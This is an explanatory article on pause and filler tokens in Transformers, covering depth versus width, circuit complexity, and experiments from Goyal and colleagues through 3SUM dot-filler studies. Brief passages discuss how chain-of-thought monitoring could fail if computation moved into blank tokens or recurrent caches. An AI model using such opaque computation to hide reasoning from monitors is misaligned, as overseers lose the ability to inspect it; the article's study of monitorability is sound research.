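# Pause Tokens and Implicit Computation: Can Extra Blank Positions Replace Sequential Depth in Transformers?

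## Depth, width and what an added position can compute

Pause tokens are extra symbols that a language model processes before it answers, and they carry no information about the question. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and run a fixed stack of layers for each token. A longer input gives such a network more positions at which to compute. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) proposed training models to use these blank positions. Researchers have since tried learned pause symbols, rows of dots and plain counting, with conflicting results.

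The better-known way to get more computation out of a model is chain of thought (CoT), in which the model writes intermediate steps and uses them as input before it answers. CoT is slower than adding blank tokens because its tokens are generated one after another, but unlike blank tokens, it leaves text that people can inspect. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that monitoring models by reading their CoT relies partly on the idea that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing. That idea would fail if blank tokens could replace the written steps.

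A blank position is any added token that carries no information about the problem. A pause token is a blank position with its own learned embedding, and the model has been trained to use it. A filler token is a blank position made of ordinary text, such as dots or counting, and the model usually hasn't been trained to use it. Padding, the usual term in theorems, means blank positions appended to an input, in a number that grows with the input's length.

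### From K tokens to the next one

Given a prompt of K tokens, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding an embedding for the token to a code for its position. The K vectors then pass through L layers. Each layer takes in K vectors and outputs K updated ones, one per token, so each token has its own column of computation.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value at every position, then compares the query at position i with the keys at positions 1 to i to get a score for each. It turns these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. A decoder-only Transformer, the type behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, masks the positions after i. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

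Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the algorithm that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write down for one layer is:

aᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = aᵢ + FeedForward(aᵢ)

A position's residual stream is a running sum that each layer adds to. Something that layer 2 adds at position 7 can still be in the stream at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it.

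After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and selects one token. It doesn't use the final-layer vectors at the other K−1 positions, but their vectors from lower layers have already influenced the last position through attention. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. To continue, the model appends the new token and runs again on K+1 tokens.

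Most of that second run would repeat the first, since the mask prevents a new token from changing anything to its left. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values of every layer in the KV cache and computes only the new column. The cache is large. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose cache takes about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens themselves, so the cache is not a working memory in which a line of reasoning builds up.

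### Counting paths

Horizontal compute, or width, is the work a model does in parallel across positions within a layer. Sequential compute, or depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines depth as the length of the critical path under unbounded parallelism, which is the running time with unlimited processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between width and depth with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles and a single hard one may require the same total computation. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, where many blanks can be filled in independently, but do little for the hard one, where each blank depends on the others.

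The forward pass can be drawn as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how each cell receives information only from the layer immediately below it, either from the same position or from positions further left. Every route from a token at the bottom to the answer at the top therefore passes through exactly L layers, no matter where it moves to the right.

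When M blank positions are appended to a K-token prompt, the next token comes out of K+M parallel computations per layer instead of K, as Goyal and colleagues put it. In a three-layer model, a route from the first token to the last position is defined by the position it occupies after the first layer and after the second. A ten-token prompt has 55 such routes. Appending 100 blank positions raises the number to 6,105, but each route is still three layers long.

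If the model instead writes M tokens of its own, the last layer's output at one position determines the token that enters the first layer at the next, so computation can pass through the L layers repeatedly. Goyal and colleagues estimate that the final token then results from roughly M·L sequential operations. For a 40-layer model with 50 added tokens, the sequential depth is 40 if the tokens are blank and about 2,000 if the model writes them.

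A layer involves more than one sequential operation. Attention sums over all positions, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so extra tokens do add a little depth when counting elementary operations instead of layers. The increase is too small to replace written steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T elementary operations for Google's Gemma 3 27B on an input of T tokens. Doubling a 1,024-token prompt with blanks raises that bound from 11,522 to 11,542. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that the depth of a standard Transformer with vectors of 4,000 numbers less than doubles when the context grows from one token to a billion.

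### A chain of five lookups

A hypothetical three-layer model has a list of a million code words, each with a successor: amber leads to birch, birch to cedar, cedar to delta, delta to ember, and ember to flint. Every layer stores a copy of the list in its feed-forward weights and can make one lookup at each position. The prompt's last token is amber, and the task is to find the word five steps on from it.

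Without blank positions, the last column starts from amber and reaches birch in layer 1, cedar in layer 2 and delta in layer 3. The stack has only three layers, so the column ends two lookups short.

If we add 100 pause tokens after the prompt, each pause position starts with no code word. In layer 1, attention at each position fetches amber from the end of the prompt, and the feed-forward network finds birch. All the pause positions hold cedar after layer 2 and delta after layer 3. The model has made 303 lookups instead of three but has got no further along the chain.

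A pause cannot start from where the previous pause finished, because each layer can use only results from the layer below. If the word delta exists at the first pause only after layer 3, the second pause cannot use it in layer 1. Position 10 at layer 2 can draw only on the layer-1 results of positions 1 to 10, and position 1,000 at layer 2 is likewise limited to layer-1 results. The KV cache does not change this, because it stores keys and values by layer. Layer 2 attends only to the layer-2 entries, which the model computed from the outputs of layer 1.

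Writing down an intermediate step changes the outcome. The first pass ends in delta, which the model writes down. Delta then enters a new column at the bottom. Layer 1 finds ember, layer 2 finds flint, and layer 3 just passes flint on.

| Added before the answer | Columns at work | Longest possible chain of lookups | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | delta |
| 100 pause tokens | 101 | 3 | delta |
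| One written word | 2 | 6 | flint |

Trained models show the same restriction. In the 2024 model Gemma 2 9B, Lepori and colleagues found that the word "bank", in a story about a fishing trip, was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and resolved to "river bank" only in deeper ones. Mozer and colleagues infer that the shallow layers at every later word have to work without that result, and that the model can revert to the financial meaning.

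However, the toy example depends on the length of the list. If the list had only 26 words, 26 blank positions could take one word each. Before it is known which words matter, each position could find its word's successor in layer 1 and the successor's successor in layer 2. The answer column would reach birch in layer 1. In layer 2 it would fetch cedar from the blank position assigned to birch and look up delta. In layer 3 it would read flint, the word two steps after delta, from the position assigned to delta. Five lookups would then fit into three layers, but this requires one position for every word that might turn up along the way.

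A task that people solve step by step may have a parallel shortcut, and blank positions can provide the room for it. For example, Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that recognising a regular language (a pattern that a machine with finite memory can check) takes a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They add that the proof concerns whether suitable weights exist, which doesn't settle whether training would find them.

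### Why a written token adds depth and a dot does not

At the end of a forward pass the model has a vector that all L layers have shaped. Selecting a token squeezes that vector into one entry of the vocabulary, about 17 bits of information at most for a vocabulary of 150,000, and hands it to the bottom of the next column. That is very little, but in the toy example one word was enough. With a dot, the same symbol goes in at the bottom whatever the vector contained, and the deep result is lost to the layers below. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe CoT as the only way for information to pass from later layers to earlier ones in a Transformer. (This holds for the ordinary design; MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out that it can fail where early layers draw on the cached results of later ones.)

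Levy and colleagues offer an analogy in which someone is working on a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and can add one word to the board in each ten-second round. The person can still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results. If the person could write only dots, they would have to start again from the original problem every round, even though the board would have one more dot each time.

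A token adds depth when it varies with the result of the computation, whether or not a human reader can tell what it means. Levy and colleagues take a procedure that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the ones before it. The procedure works just as well when it adds ten to each number it writes (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back.

A practical test is whether someone could have typed the tokens in before the run began. Engineers already rely on this distinction. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that hardware can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available, while each generated token has to wait for the ones before it. A hundred dots can go in with the prompt and share its forward pass, but a hundred words of reasoning cannot, because the model has to produce each word before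 the next.

Dots that a model generates itself are a borderline case. If the model could not have generated anything else, the dots carry no information from one column to the next. But if it could have put a comma in place of any dot, or stopped after 40 dots instead of 60, its output does carry information, and the dots act as a very terse chain of thought.

An architecture can also add depth through looping, which runs the same block of layers several times without adding parameters. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes looping as increasing a model's depth and pause tokens as increasing its width, and notes that only the pause tokens can exploit parallel hardware.

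### Circuits, AC0, TC0 and P

To prove results about these limits, theorists replace the Transformer with a simpler model, the Boolean circuit. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each computing a simple function of its input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The Transformer's layers correspond to depth, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) likens padding to a wider circuit. Theorists then study how size and depth must grow with the input length n.

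AC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. These circuits can check whether any input bit is 1, but provably cannot check whether most of the bits are 1.

TC0 adds a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. With this gate, fixed-depth circuits can count and take averages, as attention does. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that Transformers with a fixed number of layers and no CoT can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of their arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

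P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length, where each step may depend on the one before. P contains TC0, and most theorists believe that it is larger, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Many claims about what a fixed stack of layers cannot do therefore rest on the belief that P is larger than TC0.

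CoT can move a model into a higher complexity class. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth Transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. With polynomially many steps, one standard idealised Transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. With only logarithmically many, it stays within TC0. Adding polynomially many blank positions makes the circuit larger but leaves its depth fixed, so no polynomial number of pauses lets the model solve a problem outside TC0.

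These results concern inputs that grow without limit, but a 60-layer model answering a six-step question may have layers to spare and use them inefficiently. Suppose each step normally takes twelve layers but would take only eight with more parallel work. Blank positions would then let the model finish more steps in the same 60 layers. So even on problems with many steps, an uplift (the change in accuracy when an experimenter adds blank positions and keeps everything else the same) does not show that blank positions replace depth. Experiments have to establish whether blank positions help at all, in which models and after what training, and, if they do, whether the model completes longer chains of dependent steps or only does more work in parallel.

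## Training a model with pause tokens from the start

A model that has never had to use blank positions may ignore them. Goyal and colleagues therefore put pause tokens into every stage of training and compared the resulting models with others that encountered the tokens late or never. They presented the work at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and most later research on pauses builds on their method.

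### Memory tokens and thinking tokens

Learned tokens without content predate pause tokens. In *Memory Transformer* (2020), Burtsev, Kuratov and colleagues put learned memory tokens in front of a Transformer's input, where the model could use them to store information about the whole sequence. The tokens were not meant to provide extra computation, and the models were trained with them only on the target task. Goyal and colleagues describe the gains as minimal. Darcet and colleagues later added similar tokens, called registers, to image models. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) treats memory tokens and registers as the same mechanism, developed separately, and reports that registers absorbed abnormally large vectors that had been spoiling the image models' attention maps.

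*Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (presented in 2023, posted in 2024) describes Herel and Mikolov's attempt to give a network more time by inserting a "thinking token" after every word of its input. They used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 68.2 to 68.4 on one standard corpus and from 76.8 to 82.4 on another. It stayed at 19.8 on a set of maths texts. Two thinking tokens per word did worse than one, and three did worse still, perhaps because the network retained less of the earlier text. Goyal and colleagues, however, credit the method with small gains on reasoning tasks.

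An LSTM layer passes its state from each token to the next, so a blank token adds a sequential step, which it doesn't do in a Transformer. But the added steps did not improve prediction of ordinary text.

### The procedure

A language model first goes through a long pretraining stage, where it learns to predict the next token of general text, and is then finetuned on examples of a particular task. Goyal and colleagues added a single pause token to the vocabulary and used it in both stages. The token's embedding makes up about a millionth of the model's parameters.

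Ordinary text has no marked point where a question ends and an answer begins, so in pretraining there is no obvious place to append pauses. Goyal and colleagues scattered them instead. They took a sequence of 2,048 tokens, inserted pauses at uniformly random places, in a number equal to 10% of its length, and cut the result back to 2,048. The model then trained on the usual loss, with some terms left out:

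loss = − Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it), over the positions whose next token is not a pause

If a pause is inserted before "Paris" in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the token after "is" becomes a pause, and the training loss leaves out that prediction. At the pause, the model has to predict "Paris", and the loss includes that prediction. The model therefore learns to predict the next word from a pause but not to produce pauses. At a density of one in ten, most pauses stand alone and a row of ten would hardly ever occur by chance, so the model first encounters long rows in finetuning.

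For finetuning, Goyal and colleagues appended 10 or 50 pauses to each prompt, using the same number for every example of a task. They discarded the model's output at every position before the last pause and computed the loss only on the answer. Finetuning updated all the model's weights, including the pause embedding. At inference, they appended the same number of pauses to the prompt. The pauses delay only the first token of the answer.

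Goyal and colleagues trained models with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning, in pretraining only, in finetuning only, and in neither. The larger models had 24 layers and about 1.3 billion parameters (the paper calls them 1B), and the smaller ones had 12 layers and 130 million. Each trained on 200 billion tokens, including pauses, so the pause-pretrained models saw only 90% as much web text as the others.

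Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for the standard model and reused those settings for the others, which may have put the pause models at a disadvantage. However, their main results use the better of 10 and 50 pauses on each task, which favours the pause models. The five runs behind each result varied only the finetuning, so the reported spreads don't include variation between pretraining runs.

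### Results on nine tasks

The 1B model's scores are percentages, averaged over five runs and shown with standard deviations. GSM8k is scored by accuracy, and CoQA, PhysicalIQA and HellaSwag by F1, which gives partial credit. The other benchmarks are scored by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference.

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only, 10 / 50 pauses | Pretraining only | Both stages, 10 pauses | Both stages, 50 pauses |
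|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 36.4 ± 2.5 | 36.6 ± 2.2 / 40.2 ± 3.2 | 38.4 ± 2.9 | 51.7 ± 2.3 | 55.9 ± 1.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 ± 2.9 | 28.8 ± 2.8 / 28.7 ± 2.0 | 27.7 ± 2.7 | 34.8 ± 1.2 | 32.3 ± 0.8 |
| LAMBADA | 16.4 ± 1.7 | 18.4 ± 0.3 / 18.5 ± 0.6 | 13.7 ± 5.1 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 18.5 ± 0.2 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 24.3 ± 1.4 / 23.9 ± 1.3 | 24.3 ± 7.5 | 24.9 ± 1.3 | 26.9 ± 0.4 |
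| Web Questions | 13.7 ± 2.1 | 9.0 ± 4.4 / 12.4 ± 2.6 | 15.0 ± 2.5 | 13.8 ± 3.7 | 16.0 ± 1.6 |
| CoQA | 29.9 ± 1.0 | 30.7 ± 0.5 / 30.3 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 0.3 | 31.3 ± 1.1 | 31.6 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8k | 7.5 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 1.0 / 6.5 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.5 | 8.5 ± 0.9 | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 0.2 / 74.0 ± 0.2 | 74.1 ± 0.2 | 74.1 ± 0.1 | 74.2 ± 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 ± 0.1 | 37.9 ± 0.2 / 37.8 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 0.1 | 37.7 ± 0.2 | 37.8 ± 0.2 |

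With pauses in both stages, the model beat the standard one on eight of the nine tasks, but only two gains were large. Its score rose from 36.4 to 55.9 on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage, and from 26.9 to 34.8 on CommonSenseQA, where it answers everyday questions without a passage. Its score did not change on HellaSwag, where it chooses the most likely continuation of a text.

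The paper's abstract reports an 18-point gain on SQuAD, and its compute analysis attributes that gain to 10 pause tokens. The full results show gains of 15.3 points with 10 pause tokens and 19.5 with 50, neither of which matches the reported 18.

On GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems, the gain was one point, about as large as the spread between runs, and it almost disappeared with 50 pauses. A score for word overlap with the reference solutions rose a little more clearly, from 42.3 to 44.2. The use of that score suggests that the model was writing out worked solutions, as it does in the paper's illustration. If so, GSM8k did not test what pauses contribute when a model must answer immediately, because the written steps were already adding depth.

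Adding pauses in finetuning alone gave mixed results. About five tasks improved, mostly by small amounts, while GSM8k and Web Questions got worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, which finetuning then fails to undo. (Rows of full stops, given to standard models without any training on them, did nothing.)

Goyal and colleagues also tested models that had pauses only in pretraining. These models improved clearly only on CoQA and PhysicalIQA. On SQuAD they scored 38.4, against 55.9 with pauses in finetuning and inference as well. The large gains therefore needed pauses in the later stages too. If pause-pretraining simply produced a better model, the gains should have remained without those later pauses, so this result is the best evidence in the paper that the model does something useful at the pause positions.

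The 130M model improved on six tasks, including CommonSenseQA by up to 8 points, but the SQuAD gain disappeared. This surprised Goyal and colleagues, who had expected a small model to need the extra computation more than a larger one. They guess that a small model lacks the capacity to carry out many different operations at the added positions.

### Position, number and removal

In models trained with pauses throughout, putting the pauses after the prompt worked better than putting them before it on SQuAD (55.9 versus 44.0) and about equally well on CommonSenseQA (34.8 versus 34.5). In models that had pauses only in finetuning, neither position was consistently better. Pauses at the front could attend to the question because Goyal and colleagues let their finetuned models attend in both directions within the prompt. It would be strange for front pauses to help at all in a strictly left-to-right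 model, where they couldn't see the question.

The best number of pause tokens was 10 on GSM8k and 50 on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that beyond some number they overwhelm attention, which has to spread its weights over all of them.

They also varied the number of pauses at inference without retraining. A model trained with 10 pauses lost accuracy only gradually when the number ranged from 5 to 25, and with 5 it still did better than the standard model. With no pauses, the accuracy of models that had used them in both training stages collapsed. One explanation is that these models had come to do part of their computation at the pause positions. But finetuning had also trained them to begin every answer after a pause, never directly after the question, so a prompt without pauses was unfamiliar. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Halving the number of pauses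 did little harm, though, which suggests that they weren't each performing a separate, essential part of the computation.

### Ten pauses or two more layers

A model with pauses does more computation per question than one without, so the fair comparison is with some other use of the same computation. Goyal and colleagues compared pauses with extra layers. In their count, a layer that processes n tokens, each a vector of h numbers, performs about

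12nh² + 2n²h

multiplications. The second term comes from comparing positions with one another. With 100 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers it is less than 1% of the total, so cost is roughly the number of tokens times the number of layers. A 100-token prompt with 10 pauses sends 110 tokens through 24 layers, which makes 2,640 passes of one token through one layer. The same 100 tokens without pauses would need 26.4 layers to cost as much. Ten pauses are thus worth about two extra layers.

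Adding two layers would enlarge the model by roughly 10%. Goyal and colleagues argued that such a small increase doesn't normally improve SQuAD scores by anything close to 18 points, and concluded that pauses were the more efficient use of computation. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't train a 26-layer model to check it.

It also works less well for the best result. The score of 55.9 took 50 pauses, and by the same arithmetic 50 pauses on a 100-token prompt cost as much as 12 extra layers. The alternative is then a 36-layer model, half as deep again as the original, and it is far from obvious that such a model would fall short. (Longer prompts make pauses look cheaper: at 300 tokens, 50 pauses cost as much as four layers.)

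Goyal and colleagues make a parallel argument about attention heads, the separate units that do the comparing within a layer, but it seems to contain a slip. They equate 10 pauses with three additional heads, each as wide as the whole vector, and say these would add only 48 million parameters. A head of that width has four matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, or about 17 million parameters. Three of them would add about 50 million parameters in one layer, but about 1.2 billion across all 24 layers, which would nearly double the model's size.

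Pauses do have a clear advantage in speed, since they share the prompt's forward pass, while extra layers lengthen it.

### Many independent operations

Goyal and colleagues offered a theorem to explain why pauses might help. It concerns tasks in which a model must combine many pairs of inputs and then aggregate the results. Multiplying together all the pairwise sums of four numbers is a task of this sort:

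(v₁+v₂)(v₁+v₃)(v₁+v₄)(v₂+v₃)(v₂+v₄)(v₃+v₄)

It needs six additions, none of which depends on another, and then one aggregation.

The theorem assumes that each position in a layer can perform one such addition or the final aggregation, and that a vector can carry only one result. A two-layer Transformer with four input tokens can then do only four of the six additions in its first layer. If two pauses follow the input, six positions do the six additions, and the second layer multiplies the results. In general, a two-layer model without pauses can handle at most L independent operations on L inputs. With N − L pauses it can handle N, as long as N doesn't exceed a limit K, which grows with the number of parameters in the attention module. The theorem's central idea is that a layer's weights could carry out far more different operations than a short prompt has positions for.

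The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, and the most artificial is the limit of one result per vector. They note that a model whose vectors could hold several results could spread the additions over several layers. Pauses would then replace layers, but only layers that would have performed unrelated operations a few at a time. The theorem does not apply to a chain in which each operation needs the previous result.

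Goyal and colleagues give question answering as an example. With 5 possible answers and 40 pieces of evidence, a model might have to make 200 separate comparisons before it picks an answer. On this account, pauses should help more with a reading task like SQuAD than with a maths problem that has successive steps, and the results seem to confirm this.

The pattern of large gains on reading and small gains on arithmetic rests mainly on one reading task, and the smaller model did not reproduce the gain on that task. CoQA also consists of questions about a passage, but its score improved by only 1.7 points, while the score on CommonSenseQA, which has no passage to search, improved by almost eight. GSM8k is a poor test of sequential reasoning in a model that solves only 7.5% of the problems, since many failures may have nothing to do with a shortage of computation.

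### Choosing where to pause

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so later work returned to finetuning, where Goyal and colleagues had found little benefit. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, tried to choose better positions for the pauses. Their method runs the model over each training answer, inserts one pause before each of the five tokens the model gives the lowest probability, and trains on the result.

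On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 51.6% with ordinary finetuning to 56.3%, and the share of MBPP programming problems solved from 14.0% to 17.4%. Appending the pauses to the prompt instead gave 52.4% and 10.4%. On the stronger Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 8B, results ranged from 0.8 points below ordinary finetuning to 1.8 points above it. Putting a pause after every word lowered scores on a five-option maths test to between 17% and 20%, about what guessing would achieve, and several pauses in a row did worse than single ones.

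Kim, Kim and Thorne favour an explanation based on how pauses affect training, with little role for computation at inference. A pause is an unfamiliar symbol that makes the next token harder to predict. This raises the training loss on exactly the tokens that the model already found difficult, so the weights adjust more strongly to them. If this explanation is right, another way of giving hard tokens more weight during training might work just as well.

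Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, took this line further. They inserted pauses at the boundaries between reasoning steps, or between lines of code, and excluded them from the loss. Then they compared placements on Qwen3-1.7B with an equal number of pauses in each case. Relative to ordinary finetuning, the average over five maths benchmarks changed as follows:

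| Where the pauses went | Change in maths average (points) | Change in code average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | −0.9 | +1.4 |
| Random positions | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| Before low-probability tokens | −5.0 | +1.7 |
| Boundaries between steps | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The pause placement that had suited Phi-2 was the worst of the four for maths. Most of the average gain from boundary pauses comes from AMC23, a set of contest problems on which the score rose from 27.5% to 37.5%. Without AMC23, the average gain shrinks to 0.6 points. Boundary pauses still beat ordinary finetuning on the maths average in all six models tested, by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

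Small experiments suggest why the boundary might matter. In ordinary training, the model has to predict the first word of the next step from the vector at the full stop. With a pause between steps, it makes that prediction at the pause instead, which leaves the vector at the full stop free to hold other information. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the result of the current step from that vector. It was right 28.2% of the time after training with pauses, and 13.3% after training without them. In another test, a small model learned one set of number sequences and then a second. It forgot much less of the first set when it trained on the second with pauses, with a loss of about 1.5 on the old sequences instead of 6.

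Their reinforcement-learning experiments come closest to ruling out extra computation as the cause. The model generated its answers without pauses, so blank positions can't have supplied extra computation to those answers. The pauses appeared only when the algorithm calculated how to update the weights. Accuracy over four maths benchmarks still rose slightly, by 1.3 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points in a 4-billion-parameter one.

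Pauses can also speed up learning. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes models that had to find paths through a graph stored in their weights. Appending pauses to the prompt raised accuracy for a given amount of training, and models learned faster with more pauses. A researcher who stops training early could mistake this faster learning for a new ability.

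These findings don't overturn the SQuAD result. In that experiment, the advantage largely disappeared when pauses were used in pretraining but not afterwards, so better training alone cannot explain it. But a gain from pause-training is not by itself evidence that the model computes anything at the pauses. To test for that, experimenters have to remove the pauses and also train a matching model without them.

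### Letting the model decide when it is ready

*Catch Your Breath*, by a Google DeepMind team that includes Vaishnavh Nagarajan, one of the original pause researchers, revisited the training loss. In the 2023 scheme, the model answers at the last pause even if it could have answered earlier. The new scheme adds an output that means "don't know". Each time the model produces this output, it gets another position, up to a limit.

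With at most one pause per token, the loss works as follows. Let t₁ be the probability that the model assigns to the right token before the pause, t₂ the same probability after it, and d the probability of choosing to wait. The 2023 loss considers only the later prediction and equals −log t₂. The new loss is

−log[(1 − d)·t₁ + d·t₂]

The model does best by answering at once if t₁ is already high, and by waiting if t₂ is higher. Training can test both options in parallel because the pauses are in the input whether or not the model uses them.

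The DeepMind team finetuned Gemma 3 4B with three pauses after every real token, under both losses. Perplexity was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with pauses and the 2023 loss, and 10.13 with pauses and the new loss. Repeat runs differed by less than 0.01. So pauses did help a model with ordinary pretraining, contrary to the main finding of 2023. The team says this might be because they placed pauses after every token instead of at random, gave each pause in a row its own embedding, and assigned a single position code to the whole row.

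| Task | No pauses | Pauses, 2023 loss | Pauses, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag | 24.7 | 24.7 | 27.9 |

Scores on arithmetic problems, which had hardly improved in 2023, now rose by more than five points, while HellaSwag scores again stayed flat under the older loss. These results are another reason not to read much into the earlier contrast between reading and arithmetic. On GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning with three pauses after each token, so the written text provided the sequential steps and the pauses widened the computation behind each step. The gain therefore doesn't mean that pauses supplied the missing depth.

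Three pauses per token also quadruple the length of the input. To control for this, the team trained a model without pauses on sequences four times as long, all of it real text. This model had higher perplexity than the models trained with the new loss, even those with only one pause per token. The pausing models requested few extra positions after a fragment like "didn", whose continuation is obvious, and many after plural nouns such as "students" or "systems", where a sentence can continue in many ways.

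### Pretraining with equal computing budgets

The same team pretrained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from scratch, and pauses lowered perplexity under both losses. This result is the closest to a replication of pause-pretraining on a larger model, though the model is still small by current standards. Two 2026 studies at a similar scale examined more closely what the extra positions contribute.

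Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) observe in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that every position in a Transformer must both predict the next token and produce keys and values that later positions can use. They inserted a learned token after each real one and predicted the next real token from that inserted token instead. Later positions could attend to all the real tokens, but only to the 64 most recent inserted ones. The real tokens could then specialise in storing context.

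Monea and colleagues also trained a control model in which all the inserted tokens stayed visible, which amounts to an ordinary pause after every token. In the largest models, with 1.7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.458 without inserted tokens, 2.411 for the control and 2.390 for the model with separated roles. Plain pauses therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement. The rest came from separating the roles, since the control had as many positions and more memory. Average accuracies on five standard benchmarks were 63.2%, 64.3% and 66.3%, respectively. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but the researchers repeated the comparison three times at a smaller size and found the same ranking.

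Adding a token after every word nearly doubles the computation in training. The same computation could instead be used to train an ordinary model on more text. In *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) measured what that would achieve. They used a one-billion-parameter model and a variant they call a free pause. With a free pause, the model makes a second pass through the same layers at every position, starting from a learned vector. This pass reads the keys and values from the ordinary pass but stores none of its own, so it takes up no room in the context.

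After 100 billion tokens, the loss was 2.867 with pauses and 2.896 without, an improvement of 0.028 if the pauses' extra computation is not counted. The advantage shrank to 0.005 when the ordinary model trained on additional text for the same total hours on the same hardware. When the models were instead matched on arithmetic operations, the ordinary model's loss was lower by 0.006. The two measures differ because the second pass uses the chips more efficiently. Training with pauses throughout therefore had no clear advantage over training an ordinary model for longer.

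Adding pauses partway through training was more efficient than using them from the start. Langford and colleagues trained some models normally, then switched on the free pause. Switching after 42.5% of training preserved 94% of the improvement, and switching after 75% preserved 71%. Most of the benefit arrived within about 15 billion tokens of the switch. These models beat the ordinary one by 0.005 to 0.009 even when both used the same amount of computation. A model apparently needs substantial pretraining with pauses, but this can come near the end.

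## Dots in place of a chain of thought on the 3SUM problem

On reading and maths benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a model calculates anything at a blank position, because no one can say in advance what it should calculate there. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, avoided this problem by inventing tasks for which they could write down the calculation. They wanted to know whether chain of thought helps because it breaks a problem into steps or simply because it gives the model more tokens to compute with. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler text than when they answered immediately. Either Transformers couldn't use blank positions for such work, or these models had never learned to.

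Pfau and colleagues trained small models from scratch with rows of dots in place of a chain of thought. The dots are ordinary full stops, but they are more like pause tokens than filler text because the models trained on them.

### Three vectors that sum to zero

The main task is a version of 3SUM, a classical problem in computer science. The input is a list of vectors, each made up of a few digits. The model has to decide whether any three different vectors in the list add up to zero when it adds each digit separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum (addition modulo 10). For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the answer is True if there are three distinct positions i, j and k with

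xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

Pfau and colleagues give an example with four two-digit inputs: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both sums end in 0, which happens for no other triple, so the answer is True.

The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length. Four inputs make 4 triples, twelve make 220 and fourteen make 364. Attention compares positions two at a time. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied a closely related task called Match3. They proved that a single attention layer can find pairs that sum to zero, but cannot find triples that do unless its number of heads or the size of its vectors grows as some power of the list's length. They conjectured, but did not prove, that Transformers with many layers have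 a similar requirement.

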